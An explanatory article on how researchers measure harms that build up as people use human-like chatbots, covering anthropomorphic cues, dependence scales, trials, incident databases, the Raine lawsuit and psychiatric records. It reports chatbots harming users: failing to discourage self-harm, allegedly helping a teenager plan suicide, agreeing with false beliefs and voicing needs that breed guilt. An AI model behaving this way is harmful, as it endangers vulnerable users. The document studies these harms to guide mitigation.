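# How researchers find harms that emerge as people use conversational AI, and how the findings guide mitigation

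## How harm can build up in conversations with a human-like chatbot

Chatbots built on large language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it) answer in ordinary language. People use them for help with work and study, for advice, and for company. Researchers have linked some of this use to harm. Some users become distressed when a chatbot is unavailable, some trust it with decisions it handles badly, and some become more convinced of false beliefs as it agrees with them. Such harm often builds up over weeks or months without appearing in any single reply. Researchers look for it using methods from psychology, medicine and the study of human-computer interaction.

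A composite example, not a real person, shows why these harms are hard to find. A student starts using a chatbot in September to plan her coursework. In October she tells it about a quarrel with her flatmate, and it replies that it is sorry and that her anger makes sense. By December she writes to it every night and asks it how to answer her friends' messages. She has given up a weekly dinner because the chatbot is easier company, and when the service goes down for an evening she cannot sleep. A reviewer who read any one of these exchanges would see a polite and mostly sensible reply. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar student, whose decisions and attachments slowly shift even though each of her AI companion's replies passes standard safety tests.

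### Cue, perception and harm

An *anthropomorphic cue* is a feature of a system that invites people to see it as human-like. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, lists nineteen such features, ranging from the pronoun "I" and a human name to claims of a personal history, affection for the user and loneliness when the user is away. Designers add some of these on purpose, while others come from the training data. The paper cites an analysis in which a fifth of the dialogues in common training sources contained statements that would count as anthropomorphic if a machine produced them, such as a claim to have cried at a film.

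Users have an *anthropomorphic perception* of a system when they attribute human qualities to it. Psychologists regard this as largely involuntary. People know more about humans than about anything else, so they use human traits to fill gaps in their understanding of other things. Lonely people do this more readily.

A human-like cue may not change how people perceive a chatbot, and the same cue can produce several perceptions. *I Am the One and Only, Your Cyber BFF*, an essay on the ICLR Blogposts site, gives the example of a chatbot that says a heartfelt exchange felt authentic to it. One reader may take this as a sign of emotion and grow attached, while another may take it as a sign of self-awareness and expect too much of the system. Even a disclaimer that begins "As an AI, I" can make a chatbot seem human-like, since the chatbot still refers to itself as "I".

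Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, tested how much human-like cues change the way people perceive a chatbot. They gave 2,400 people in six countries one of four versions of the same chatbot. The most human-like version had a name, a casual tone, varied response times and a warm manner. People rated it about 0.39 points more human-like, on a five-point scale, than the plainest version. The difference was clear in Brazil, Germany and the United States but too small to tell from chance in Egypt, India and Japan, where groups of about 100 people per version may have been too small to detect a modest effect. In the experiment in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), writing style had more effect than appearance, and a human photo and name had little effect when the text read like a machine's.

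*Interaction harm* is harm that arises from the exchange between user and system, usually over repeated use, rather than from a single output. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) observe that the same sympathetic reply can console one user, trap another and strengthen a third user's delusion. They also argue that a warm chatbot and a cool, practical one could do the same harm if users have unlimited access to both. They offer no measurements for that claim, but it is a good reason to keep the three terms separate, since a chatbot with many human-like cues may harm nobody and a person may come to depend on one she regards as a machine.

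### The pathway from cue to harm

Drawing largely on earlier research into social robots and voice assistants, Akbulut and colleagues describe how a cue leads users to perceive a system as human-like, which in turn feeds trust and emotional attachment. They identify trust and attachment as the two mechanisms most likely to lead to harm in the near term. They accept trust that matches what a system can do, but worry about trust based on a feeling of closeness, because feeling close to a system is not evidence that its advice is good.

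A human-like chatbot can harm a user in five ways. She may overshare, telling it things she would tell only a partner or close friend, and then lose control of the data. She becomes easier to manipulate, and she loses some autonomy even if nobody intends it, because she starts to defer to the views the chatbot expresses. She may over-rely on it, for instance by taking a mental health crisis to a system that usually imitates a professional's response but strays from it at the wrong moment. She may feel betrayed when a "friend" produces something cold or nonsensical. And she may come to feel a duty towards the chatbot, checking on it compulsively and feeling guilty when she cannot meet the needs it says it has.

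Much of this was conjecture in 2024. The link from human-like cues to users' perceptions had the firmest support, from decades of experiments with computers and robots. Evidence for the link from perception to trust came from studies of voice assistants, while evidence on disclosure, disappointment and guilt came from the accounts of people who used companion chatbots. Such accounts show that people have these experiences, but not whether human-like cues cause them or how many users share them. The passages on manipulation and over-reliance on emotional support rest mostly on plausibility and are worded with "may" and "could". The paper noted that little work existed on measuring how such behaviour affects users, and that some perceptions might lead to no harm. It also described three society-wide risks, which it called hypothetical: people withdrawing from one another, retreating into private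 worlds of belief, and ending up socially unfulfilled.

Later experiments have not confirmed the whole chain. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had participants play a game in which they chose how many points to entrust to the chatbot. People wrote more to the most human-like version but entrusted it with no more points than the least human-like one, and further statistical tests ruled out all but a small difference. This is evidence against the idea that human-likeness automatically increases trust, but only for a single conversation on an everyday topic, not for use like the student's in December. In the trials in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), attachment was highest when the chatbot sought a relationship moderately and lower when it did so strongly.

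Akbulut and colleagues recommended research that identifies harms as they surface in use, so that developers can match mitigations to specific harms. For example, stronger privacy protection may help if a chatbot's friendly manner leads people to overshare, while users who become psychologically dependent because of it may need a way to reach a human professional. Developers could not choose these mitigations in advance from the list of cues, because some cues are unplanned and the same cue can be welcome in one setting and damaging in another.

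### What short tests miss

A typical safety test sends a model a fixed prompt and scores the reply. Ibrahim, Huang and their co-authors call such tests static and model-only, and argue that they miss interaction harms.

Some of the risk comes from how long a conversation lasts. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduced AnthroBench, a test in which a simulated user (a language model that plays a person) holds five-turn conversations with the model under test. For nine of the 14 human-like behaviours tracked, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening turn, where a one-reply test would have missed them. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) examined much longer histories. It replayed real conversations from 18 people who had reported psychological harm and scored how current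 models would have replied. Adding 350 earlier messages before a conversation in which the user expressed suicidal thoughts raised the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. The researchers chose these conversations because they were harmful, so the figures describe models under bad conditions, not ordinary use.

Counting turns does not capture elapsed time either. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares a user who shows signs of mental distress ten times in one conversation with one who does so once a week for ten weeks. The amount of text may be about the same, but the first user may be exploring a subject, while the second may be getting worse.

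Static tests also don't account for differences between users. Researchers or crowdworkers write the prompts, but real users differ in age, expertise and state of mind, and models adjust their responses accordingly. Ibrahim, Huang and their co-authors cite studies in which models' refusals of dangerous requests varied depending on who seemed to be asking.

Their most basic objection is to what the tests measure, since labelling a reply "manipulative" does not show that it changed anyone's mind. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from medicine of the difference between a model's performance on a test and its effect on users. When three models were given written medical scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public who worked through the same scenarios with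 the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than people who used a web search or their own knowledge. Users left out symptoms and passed over correct suggestions, and models misread questions. Neither scores on medical exam questions nor tests with simulated patients predicted these failures. The experiment shows that a model can score well on a test while people get much less out of using it, but the models are now old and the task took one sitting, so it does not show harm building up.

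Static tests are still useful where the content itself is the problem, as with toxic or illegal text, because classifying the output is enough to detect the harm. Fixed prompts are also easy to rerun on every new version of a model. They can even help with interaction harms once an experiment has linked a behaviour to its effect on people. As a step towards this, the AnthroBench study had 1,101 people talk to either a version of a chatbot that showed many of the tracked behaviours or one that showed few. People rated the first version 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25. This links the behaviours to how human-like the chatbot seems, but the study did not test whether they lead to harm.

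Automated tests have since grown much larger. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, ran ten models through 48,540 simulated conversations, scored on 809 measures of helpful or harmful behaviour. The models showed the helpful behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful ones in only 53.1%. A developer can repeat such a test before each release to see which behaviours got worse. But each conversation lasts six turns and no person takes part, and the researchers write that evaluation must ultimately relate behaviour to validated human outcomes.

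### Which study answers which question

*Prevalence* is the share of messages, conversations or users that show a given feature in a stated period, and it can vary greatly depending on which of the three is counted. Suppose 1,000 people each hold 100 conversations of 50 messages in a month, and ten of them each express distress about losing the chatbot in 20 conversations, in one message each time. The prevalence is then 1% of users, 0.2% of conversations and 0.004% of messages. All three figures are correct, so a company and its critics could each cite the one they prefer.

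*Confounding* occurs when a third factor affects both use and outcome, creating a false or distorted link between them. If heavy users of companion chatbots are lonelier than other people, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or a bereavement may have both made them lonely and led them to the chatbot. Loneliness itself can also lead people to use chatbots more. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) cautions that the parallel with social media suggests mechanisms to investigate but does not justify assuming that repeated use of AI does harm.

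*Random assignment* deals with confounding by letting chance decide which group each person joins. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 people to use one of the three models or whatever method they would normally use at home. This spreads lonely, anxious or well-informed people roughly evenly across the groups, so any later difference larger than luck would produce comes from the assignment. The method also works over longer periods. In a study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), participants talked to their assigned chatbot every other day for three weeks. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people drop out of such trials and behave differently when they know researchers will read their chats, and that few trials last more than a few weeks.

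No single design covers everything, so researchers work through several, roughly in this order.

| Step | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Define the harm and choose measures | What would count as a case? | Whether there are any cases |
| Collect incident reports, complaints and clinical records | Does it happen? | How often, and whether the chatbot caused it |
| Read the chat logs of people who report harm | How does it unfold, and what might explain it? | Whether the logs of unharmed users look the same |
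| Label large sets of conversations | How often does it show up in use? | What happens to the person outside the chat |
| Follow users over time | To whom does it happen, and when? | The cause, because of confounding |
| Run a randomised trial | Why does it happen: does this behaviour produce this outcome? | Rare harms, and harms slower than the trial |
| Test models with simulated users or replayed conversations | Does this model still show the behaviour? | Whether people come to harm |
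| Change the product and compare outcomes with and without the change | Did the fix work? | New harms that nobody measured |

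## Defining the harm and choosing what to measure

Before researchers can test the worry that "a warm assistant makes people dependent", they have to define its terms. "Warm" could mean a friendly tone or a declaration of love, and "dependent" could mean a habit, an attachment or *emotional dependence*. Emotional dependence is relying on a chatbot for emotional needs so heavily that the person neglects other sources of support or becomes distressed when the chatbot is unavailable. Researchers also have to decide how long the effect should take to appear, what to compare the warm assistant with, and which people they are worried about.

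*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports a month-long trial in which researchers adjusted a model's *relationship-seeking behaviour*, meaning behaviour that builds a personal bond, such as self-disclosure, simulated emotion and signs of investment in the user.

| Part of the claim | What it specifies | Choice in the trial |
|---|---|---|
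| Exposure | What the chatbot does, and how much of it people get | One of five strengths of relationship-seeking behaviour, in 5–10 minute conversations every weekday |
| Intermediate step | The change in the user that would lead to harm | Attachment, including sadness when the week's conversations end |
| Outcome | The harm itself | Worse scores for loneliness, social connection, depression and anxiety, or wellbeing |
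| Time window | How long the effect has to appear | Four weeks |
| Comparison | What would have happened otherwise | Versions of the same model that avoided a relationship |
| Group at risk | Who might come to harm | UK adults in general |

People who talked to the relationship-seeking versions were sadder when the week's conversations ended, by about 6 points out of 100. Their health and social connection were no different. So the claim holds if dependence means attachment, but not if it means worse health, at least over a month. The choice of group also matters, because a sample of the general public contains few people in crisis and its average could miss serious harm to them.

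The comparison also limits what a study can show. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use different versions of ChatGPT for four weeks. Average loneliness fell slightly, but every participant used a chatbot, so the holidays or the time of year could explain the fall. The researchers first measured emotional dependence after a week of use, so any dependence formed in that week counted as part of the starting level.

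### Model behaviour, warning signs and outcomes

When the student in the earlier example told her chatbot about a quarrel, its reply that it was sorry was model behaviour. Her writing to it every night is a *warning sign*, a pattern that may come before harm but is also common among unharmed users. The dinner she gave up and the sleep she lost are outcomes.

Researchers can measure model behaviour from transcripts alone, but they have to decide how broadly to define it. For *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026) read 2,000 ChatGPT replies from a public collection, as well as replies to 100 prompts written to draw out human-like language. They identified 17 human-like behaviours, including empathy, simulated enthusiasm and claims to autonomy. Their definition is broad enough to include "I apologize for the confusion". A developer who used the whole list to measure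 risk would therefore penalise ordinary politeness along with claims of affection.

Researchers can easily misread warning signs that are simple to collect, such as how often or how long people use a chatbot. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 people in the United States aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. The 74 who called themselves dependent typically used one several times a day, while the others used one several times a week, and the dependent group's use had also grown more. Session length did not clearly separate the groups, although laws on companion chatbots tend to focus on long sessions. Frequent use is also not necessarily harmful. Fang and colleagues cite research on online games in which heavily involved players had better psychosocial outcomes than lonely people who played casually.

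### What the questionnaires cover

The eight-item UCLA Loneliness Scale measures how lonely a person feels. People rate how often statements such as "I lack companionship" and "I feel left out" apply to them, from 1 (never) to 4 (often). Researchers reverse the scores for positive statements, such as "I am an outgoing person", and then average all the answers. In Fang and colleagues' study, people who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, by 0.03 points for each standard deviation (a measure of how widely people differ) of extra use. With 981 participants, chance was a very unlikely explanation. But the difference is about what would result if one person in four moved one answer by one step, which changes a person's score by 0.125. A few people could still have become much lonelier even though the average difference was small, which is a reason to report the number of large changes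 as well.

The six-item Lubben Social Network Scale counts how many relatives and how many friends someone is in touch with, can talk to about private matters and could call on for help. Each answer scores from 0 (none) to 5 (nine or more), for a total between 0 and 30. A total below 12 indicates social isolation. According to *Social factors and the prevalence of social isolation*, such a score means that, on average, fewer than two people are available for each kind of contact or support.

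Researchers designed the scale for older adults, as *Social Isolation and Loneliness among Near-Centenarians and Centenarians* notes, so the cut-off may not suit a 20-year-old. The scale also groups five to eight friends into a single answer, so someone whose circle of close friends shrinks from eight to five keeps the same score. The student might still score well because she hears from her friends and replies to them, even though the chatbot helps her write the replies.

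The PHQ-GAD-4, also called the PHQ-4, has two questions about depression and two about anxiety, each scored from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). *Association of Moral Distress with Anxiety, Depression, and an Intention to Leave*, a study of intensive-care nurses, classifies a total score of 0–2 as normal, 3–5 as mild, 6–8 as moderate and 9–12 as severe. A two-point rise therefore may or may not move someone into a more severe category.

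The PHQ-4 screens for illness but does not diagnose it. *Cross-Sectional Analysis of Mental Health among University Students* reports that a cut-off of 3 or more on the depression questions identifies 83% of people with major depression and correctly rules out 92% of people without it. If 50 in every 1,000 users had major depression, the questions would flag about 42 of those 50 and 76 of the other 950. A company that counted all 118 as depressed would be wrong about most of them.

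The WHO-5 Well-Being Index has five positive statements, such as "I woke up feeling fresh and rested", which people rate from 0 to 5 by how often they have felt that way. Multiplying the total by four gives a score out of 100. According to a scoring sheet from the WHO Collaborating Center for Mental Health, a total below 13 out of 25 indicates poor wellbeing, and a 10% difference is a significant change. A person's total out of 25 has to change by at least three points to reach that 10%.

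Other scales deal with chatbot use itself. Fang and colleagues measured problematic use with 11 statements about problems such as failed attempts to cut down, lost sleep and hiding chatbot use from family. They measured emotional dependence with five statements adapted from a scale about dependence on other people, including "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot". After a week of use, the average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, which leaves little room to detect improvement.

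The problematic-use scale also combines warning signs with outcomes. "I progressively spend more time on the chatbot" describes use, while lost sleep and abandoned hobbies are harms. Heavy users score higher partly because some statements describe heavy use, which accounts for part of the link Fang and colleagues found between daily use and problematic use. If a time limit lowered the total score, a company would still need to check whether people were sleeping better or had merely stopped agreeing that they spent too long on the chatbot.

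### Whether a scale measures what its name suggests

*Construct validity* is the extent to which a measure captures what it is named after. *Measuring Love Toward AI* (2026) shows how researchers test it for a new scale. The team drew up statements from earlier research and expert advice, then refined them using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which answers rise and fall together. Next, they checked that scores agreed with related measures, differed from measures of other things and separated groups that ought to differ. Finally, they tested whether scores were related to other things that theory linked to love.

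The statements in a questionnaire can fit together well and still measure the wrong thing. The dependency scale in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) includes "It helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone". This statement fits the rest of the scale well but describes a benefit, so someone whom a chatbot had helped through a lonely month would score as more dependent. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) has statements closer to dependence, such as feeling sad and anxious about losing the emotional connection with an AI. It also has reversed statements, such as not needing any emotional support from an AI, which help identify people who agree with everything.

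A scale can also miss people who think they have the problem. The 74 young adults who told Milton and colleagues that they were dependent on chatbots scored, on average, on the "disagree" side of every dependence scale. Their typical response to a statement that they were emotionally dependent was the lowest possible. Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales do not match what young adults mean by dependence, which is using a chatbot constantly, doing things faster with it and handing over learning and decisions to it. But only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship, so their low scores for emotional dependence may be accurate. The study is a good reason to measure practical and emotional dependence separately, but weaker evidence that the emotional scales fail for people attached to a companion chatbot.

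*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* uses a narrower definition. It classes people as showing signs of dependency if they grew sadder about parting from the chatbot while liking it less, as 23% of participants did. Another 45% grew sadder about parting and liked it more, which the researchers regarded as ordinary engagement. The student, who finds the chatbot easier company than her friends, could well be in that larger group.

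### Self-report, behaviour and text

Loneliness is a feeling, so researchers usually have to ask people about it. Fang and colleagues point out that this assumes truthful answers, and to agree with one of their own statements, people must admit that they have deceived their families or therapists. People may also misjudge themselves. Mitchell and colleagues cite research suggesting that users overestimate how much models help them and misjudge how much they depend on them.

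Behavioural measures, such as how often people open the chatbot and whether they choose to say goodbye to it at the end of a trial, avoid some of these problems. But people may use a chatbot often because they have a deadline, or say goodbye out of politeness. Logs usually cover one product, so someone who switches to a rival appears to have stopped using chatbots. Even time spent can be an estimate. Fang and colleagues calculated it from the messages exchanged.

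A language model can also estimate how lonely a person is from her messages. This takes little effort, but the estimate is not equivalent to a score on the UCLA scale, where her answers reflect her own judgement of her whole life. The model has only what she chose to type. If she uses the chatbot for coursework, she may never mention that she eats alone. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a lack of such remarks does not show that a person isn't lonely. They regard estimates from text as weak approximations that may not hold in other contexts, and note that existing measures lean towards Western ways of expressing distress.

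Fang and colleagues' results show how the setting could distort such an estimate. The researchers randomly assigned people to type or speak to ChatGPT. Those who typed disclosed more about themselves and showed more emotion in their messages, perhaps because typing is more private. Yet the groups' loneliness scores differed by only a few hundredths of a point. A model that estimated loneliness from the messages would probably have rated the typists lonelier.

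To validate such an estimate, researchers would need to give the same people the questionnaire and compare their scores with the estimates across topics, cultures and ways of using the chatbot. They would also need to check that the estimate changes when a person's loneliness does. Agreement between the model and human readers shows only that a message expresses loneliness, not that its author is lonely in general.

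### Counting over time

When researchers count mentions of distress in messages, they also need the dates. Mitchell and colleagues compare a user who mentions distress ten times in one conversation with a user who mentions it once a week for ten weeks. The totals are the same, but the first user mentioned distress in only one week and the second in ten, which shows whose distress has lasted. Lasting distress is not always more urgent, because an evening of despair can be an emergency, and a system that waited for a pattern would respond too late.

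To show that someone is getting worse, researchers need to see mentions of despair become more frequent or more severe. One mention a week for ten weeks does not show this. Researchers also need to know how much the person wrote, since someone who starts using a chatbot twice as often may mention despair twice as often without feeling any worse. Mitchell and colleagues propose applying methods from the study of dynamic systems, which use repeated measurements to estimate how fast something is changing and when the change speeds up.

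Timing can affect questionnaire results too. In the relationship-seeking trial, sadness about parting rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. A study that stopped a week earlier would have found a much smaller increase.

### Measuring benefits as well

A study that measures only harm makes any change that drives people away look like an improvement, even if they lose something they valued. Relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood after a conversation by about 2.5 points out of 100 more than relationship-avoiding ones did. This advantage shrank over the month and brought no lasting gain in wellbeing, but developers who want to make a chatbot less warm should know about it. One participant in Milton and colleagues' study who felt dependent said that feedback from a chatbot had helped them be more social, and another used a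 chatbot for support when no people were available. Researchers judging a mitigation that took this support away would need to find out what such people turned to instead.

Some scales cannot show a benefit for people who start with no symptoms. On the PHQ-4, for example, these people already have the best possible score, zero. The WHO-5 can show a benefit for them because its statements describe feeling well. Mitchell and colleagues also list scales for personal growth and a sense of purpose. A study of someone like the student would need to record her coursework as well as her sleep and friendships, because a change that brought back the weekly dinner might also take away the help she came for.

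## Finding cases through incident reports, complaints and clinical records

Questionnaires reach only the people researchers think to ask. To discover a harm, researchers usually begin with people who have already told someone about it, such as a regulator, a lawyer, an online forum or a psychiatrist. An *incident report* records an event in which someone says an AI system caused or contributed to harm. These reports can show what kinds of harm occur and how they unfolded, but most cases are never recorded in one.

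*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six points at which a case can drop out before it reaches a public database. The harm has to be detectable. Someone has to recognise that an AI system played a part, a record has to survive, and the record has to reach a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. The case of the student who gave up her weekly dinner would probably drop out at the second point, because she would blame her lost sleep on a busy term.

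These losses multiply. If half of the remaining cases got past each point (an invented figure), fewer than 2 in 100 would reach the database. The real rates depend on the harm. A shocking reply that spreads on social media gets through easily, especially if the victim speaks English and has the means to complain. Interaction harms often build slowly, with no single dramatic moment, and most harm like that doesn't reach the database.

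### Complaints, lawsuits and support groups

Complaining to a consumer regulator takes a few minutes and requires no lawyer or diagnosis. In October 2025, *WIRED* reported on 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT that the US Federal Trade Commission had received since early 2023. Most concerned ordinary matters such as cancelling a subscription, but a handful described delusions, paranoia or spiritual crises. Few people upset by a chatbot would think of writing to a consumer regulator, and those who do may leave out their medical history or the chatbot's words.

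A lawsuit gives far more detail. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in a California court over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam. According to their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, came to confide in it, and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm. In its November 2025 reply, OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

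Lawsuits can give researchers dated messages and sometimes internal company documents, which a complaint form would not provide. But each side selects the passages that help it, and a legal complaint contains allegations rather than findings. Cases that reach court are also unusual, because someone must have died or suffered serious harm, the family must have found the chat logs, and a lawyer must think the case worth bringing. Many suits end without a trial, and a settlement can leave the evidence unpublished. In January 2026, for example, Google and Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters, agreed to settle suits over suicides and other harm to teenagers.

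Support groups hear from people who would never sue, including relatives who watched a problem develop. Members of one group, the Human Line Project, have donated their chat logs to researchers. People usually join after deciding that a chatbot caused the harm. Those who are still absorbed in the conversations, or who attribute the harm to something else such as a bereavement, have no reason to join.

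### Incident databases and the press

Two public databases collect reports about all kinds of AI, and both depend mainly on news coverage. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from volunteers, and human editors decide what counts as an incident. It held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues examined it. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, an average of about 40 each. Most of them seem to submit articles they happen to come across, so the database's coverage depends heavily on what a small group of people reads.

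The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, is larger and more automated. It takes clusters of articles from a news service and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated stories. It held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The system groups articles within a four-day window, so later coverage of the same event may become a separate entry. Adam Raine's death, for example, could have several entries because it was in the news when his parents sued in August and again when OpenAI replied in November.

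The sorting also lets through what Mengesha and colleagues call composite narratives, which are articles about a pattern or a general danger rather than a single event. In October 2026, for example, Harrison Dupré (2026) wrote in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, on the news site Futurism, that a recent paper had linked extensive chatbot use to "severe negative outcomes", including self-harm. The headline made the stronger claim that new research had found chatbots "appear to be causing" serious psychological harms. The paper, *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026), is a perspective piece that first appeared as a preprint in April and then in the journal *JMIR Mental Health*. It separates the mechanisms that have direct evidence from those it proposes as hypotheses still to be tested. It draws on existing research and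 reports no new patients, so a database that counted the news article as an incident would be counting earlier cases again.

Journalists also choose the most serious cases. Chung et al. (2026) reviewed press reports of psychiatric harm linked to chatbots, and the team's summary, Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health*, counts 71 articles about 36 cases. The coverage concentrated on severe outcomes, particularly suicides among young people, and 51 of the 60 articles with usable data included calls for regulation. Some crises occurred within 48 hours of first use and others after months of use. These reports are useful for learning what the worst outcomes look like, but they don't show that suicide is the typical harm, because someone who quietly becomes dependent on a chatbot is unlikely to make the news.

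Even medical reviews can make cases hard to count. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a 2026 review, lists published cases in a table with columns for exposure, outcome and vulnerability, which makes them easy to compare. But the number of rows is not the number of patients, because "Case 13" is the whole of Chung's review, which covers 36 people, and "Case 14" is a review of 60 studies of ChatGPT in clinical work.

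### Why 77 reports against eight do not mean ten times the harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried out their method on chatbots and self-harm. They first defined their question: among conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, in how many does the chatbot encourage those thoughts or fail to discourage them? They then searched the OECD monitor and found eight full matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025.

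Most of the matches were reports of physical self-harm, the lawsuits that followed, or composite narratives about how chatbots tend to respond. After the researchers removed the composites and duplicates, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Four cases are too few to establish a trend. If the risk were the same in both years, at least three of the four would still fall in the second year 31% of the time.

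The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six described individuals, three reported safety tests and three were composites. The researchers had a language model estimate how many instances of harm each entry represented, and the total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of that rise came from two composite entries. One was based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking, so the company's decision to publish a figure made harm appear to rise sharply.

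Since the databases could not answer the question, the researchers estimated the number of conversations from other sources, in three steps:

1. They combined figures for ChatGPT's users and its share of web traffic to estimate how many people in the US used any chatbot each week. This rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They multiplied by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for the share of weekly users whose conversations contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
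3. They multiplied by the share of poor replies, which they took from OpenAI's tests of successive models: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that. This gave about 2.4 million conversations with a poor reply in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

By these estimates, harm grew 1.7-fold while exposure tripled. The share of relevant conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. The researchers call this pattern "mitigating", meaning that more people are exposed but each exposure is less harmful.

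The estimate is much better than a count of news stories, but its inputs are weak. OpenAI measured the share of poor replies on conversations it described as challenging, so applying that share to every relevant conversation probably makes the totals too high. The 0.15% comes from a single announcement in October 2025, and the researchers applied it to both years, so the tripling of exposure reflects only growth in users. The estimate also uses ChatGPT data to represent every other chatbot, including the character-based services popular with teenagers. The results favour the view that conversations became safer, but they are not conclusive. When the researchers allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, "mitigating" received a weight of 59%, "unclassifiable" received 32%, and "escalating", where use does not fall and each use becomes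 more harmful, received 10%.

Surveys suggest that the databases miss many cases. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That is about 500 young people, compared with a handful of individual cases in either database. Some of them may have misread a clumsy reply or answered the survey carelessly, but even if nine in ten were wrong, about 50 would remain.

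### Forum posts

People post on forums about experiences too ordinary for a newspaper, often while they are still using the chatbot. One of the first studies to use such posts was *Too Human and Not Human Enough*, in which Laestadius and colleagues analysed 582 posts that users of the companion app Replika had written on Reddit between 2017 and 2021. The researchers developed their categories from a close reading of the posts instead of starting with a fixed list. They found signs of emotional dependence, which was unusual in that users felt Replika had needs of its own and that they had to look after it. This finding was an important source for the later worry that people come to feel a duty towards a chatbot. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that the study also identified features that may encourage dependence, such as a human-like appearance and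 Replika's expressions of intense need. Most of the posts date from before modern language models, so they show that the problem can occur, but not how current products behave.

Forum studies are now far larger. For *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities and extracted 8,207 descriptions of exchanges between people and AI companions. They sorted the companions into ten roles, such as soulmate, coach and guardian, and looked for six signs of behavioural addiction, including failed attempts to quit and damage to life offline. AI romantic partners were often associated with people using the chatbot to change their mood (38%) and with strong attachment (15%). Disruption to daily life came up more often with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%), although these companions also brought practical benefits.

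The finding about coaches is a useful lead because a developer worried about dependence might otherwise look only at romantic characters. It doesn't show that coaching chatbots disrupt lives, since people whose lives are already disordered have more reason to want a coach. Agarwal and colleagues stress that they inferred the signs of addiction from what people wrote and did not diagnose anyone. Using a chatbot to lift one's mood is not harmful in itself.

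The choice of posts also affects the results. The Replika community supplied 62% of them, although it has only 81,000 members and the Character.AI community has 1.5 million. The researchers kept posts from the Character.AI community only if their upvotes exceeded their downvotes by more than 25. This filter favours stories that other users found funny, moving or alarming, and may have excluded duller accounts, such as one of slowly losing touch with friends.

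### Psychiatric notes

One advantage of clinical records over forum posts is that a trained person has examined the patient. Olsen and colleagues searched the electronic notes of nearly 54,000 patients of a Danish regional psychiatric service for mentions of chatbots, then read the notes they found. They identified 38 patients whose chatbot use might have had harmful consequences. Worsening delusions were the most common problem, and other notes described suicidal thoughts, mania and eating disorders. The search also found patients who had used chatbots in apparently helpful ways, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

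The share of patients whom chatbots harmed could be higher or lower than 0.07% (38 of 54,000). Psychiatrists did not routinely ask about chatbots in those years, so a case appears in the notes only if the patient or a relative brought up the chatbot and the clinician thought it worth writing down. The figure could also be too high, because the illness sometimes causes the chatbot use. A patient who is becoming manic, for example, may spend all night on a chatbot. And the records cover only people ill enough to need psychiatric care, which leaves out someone like the student.

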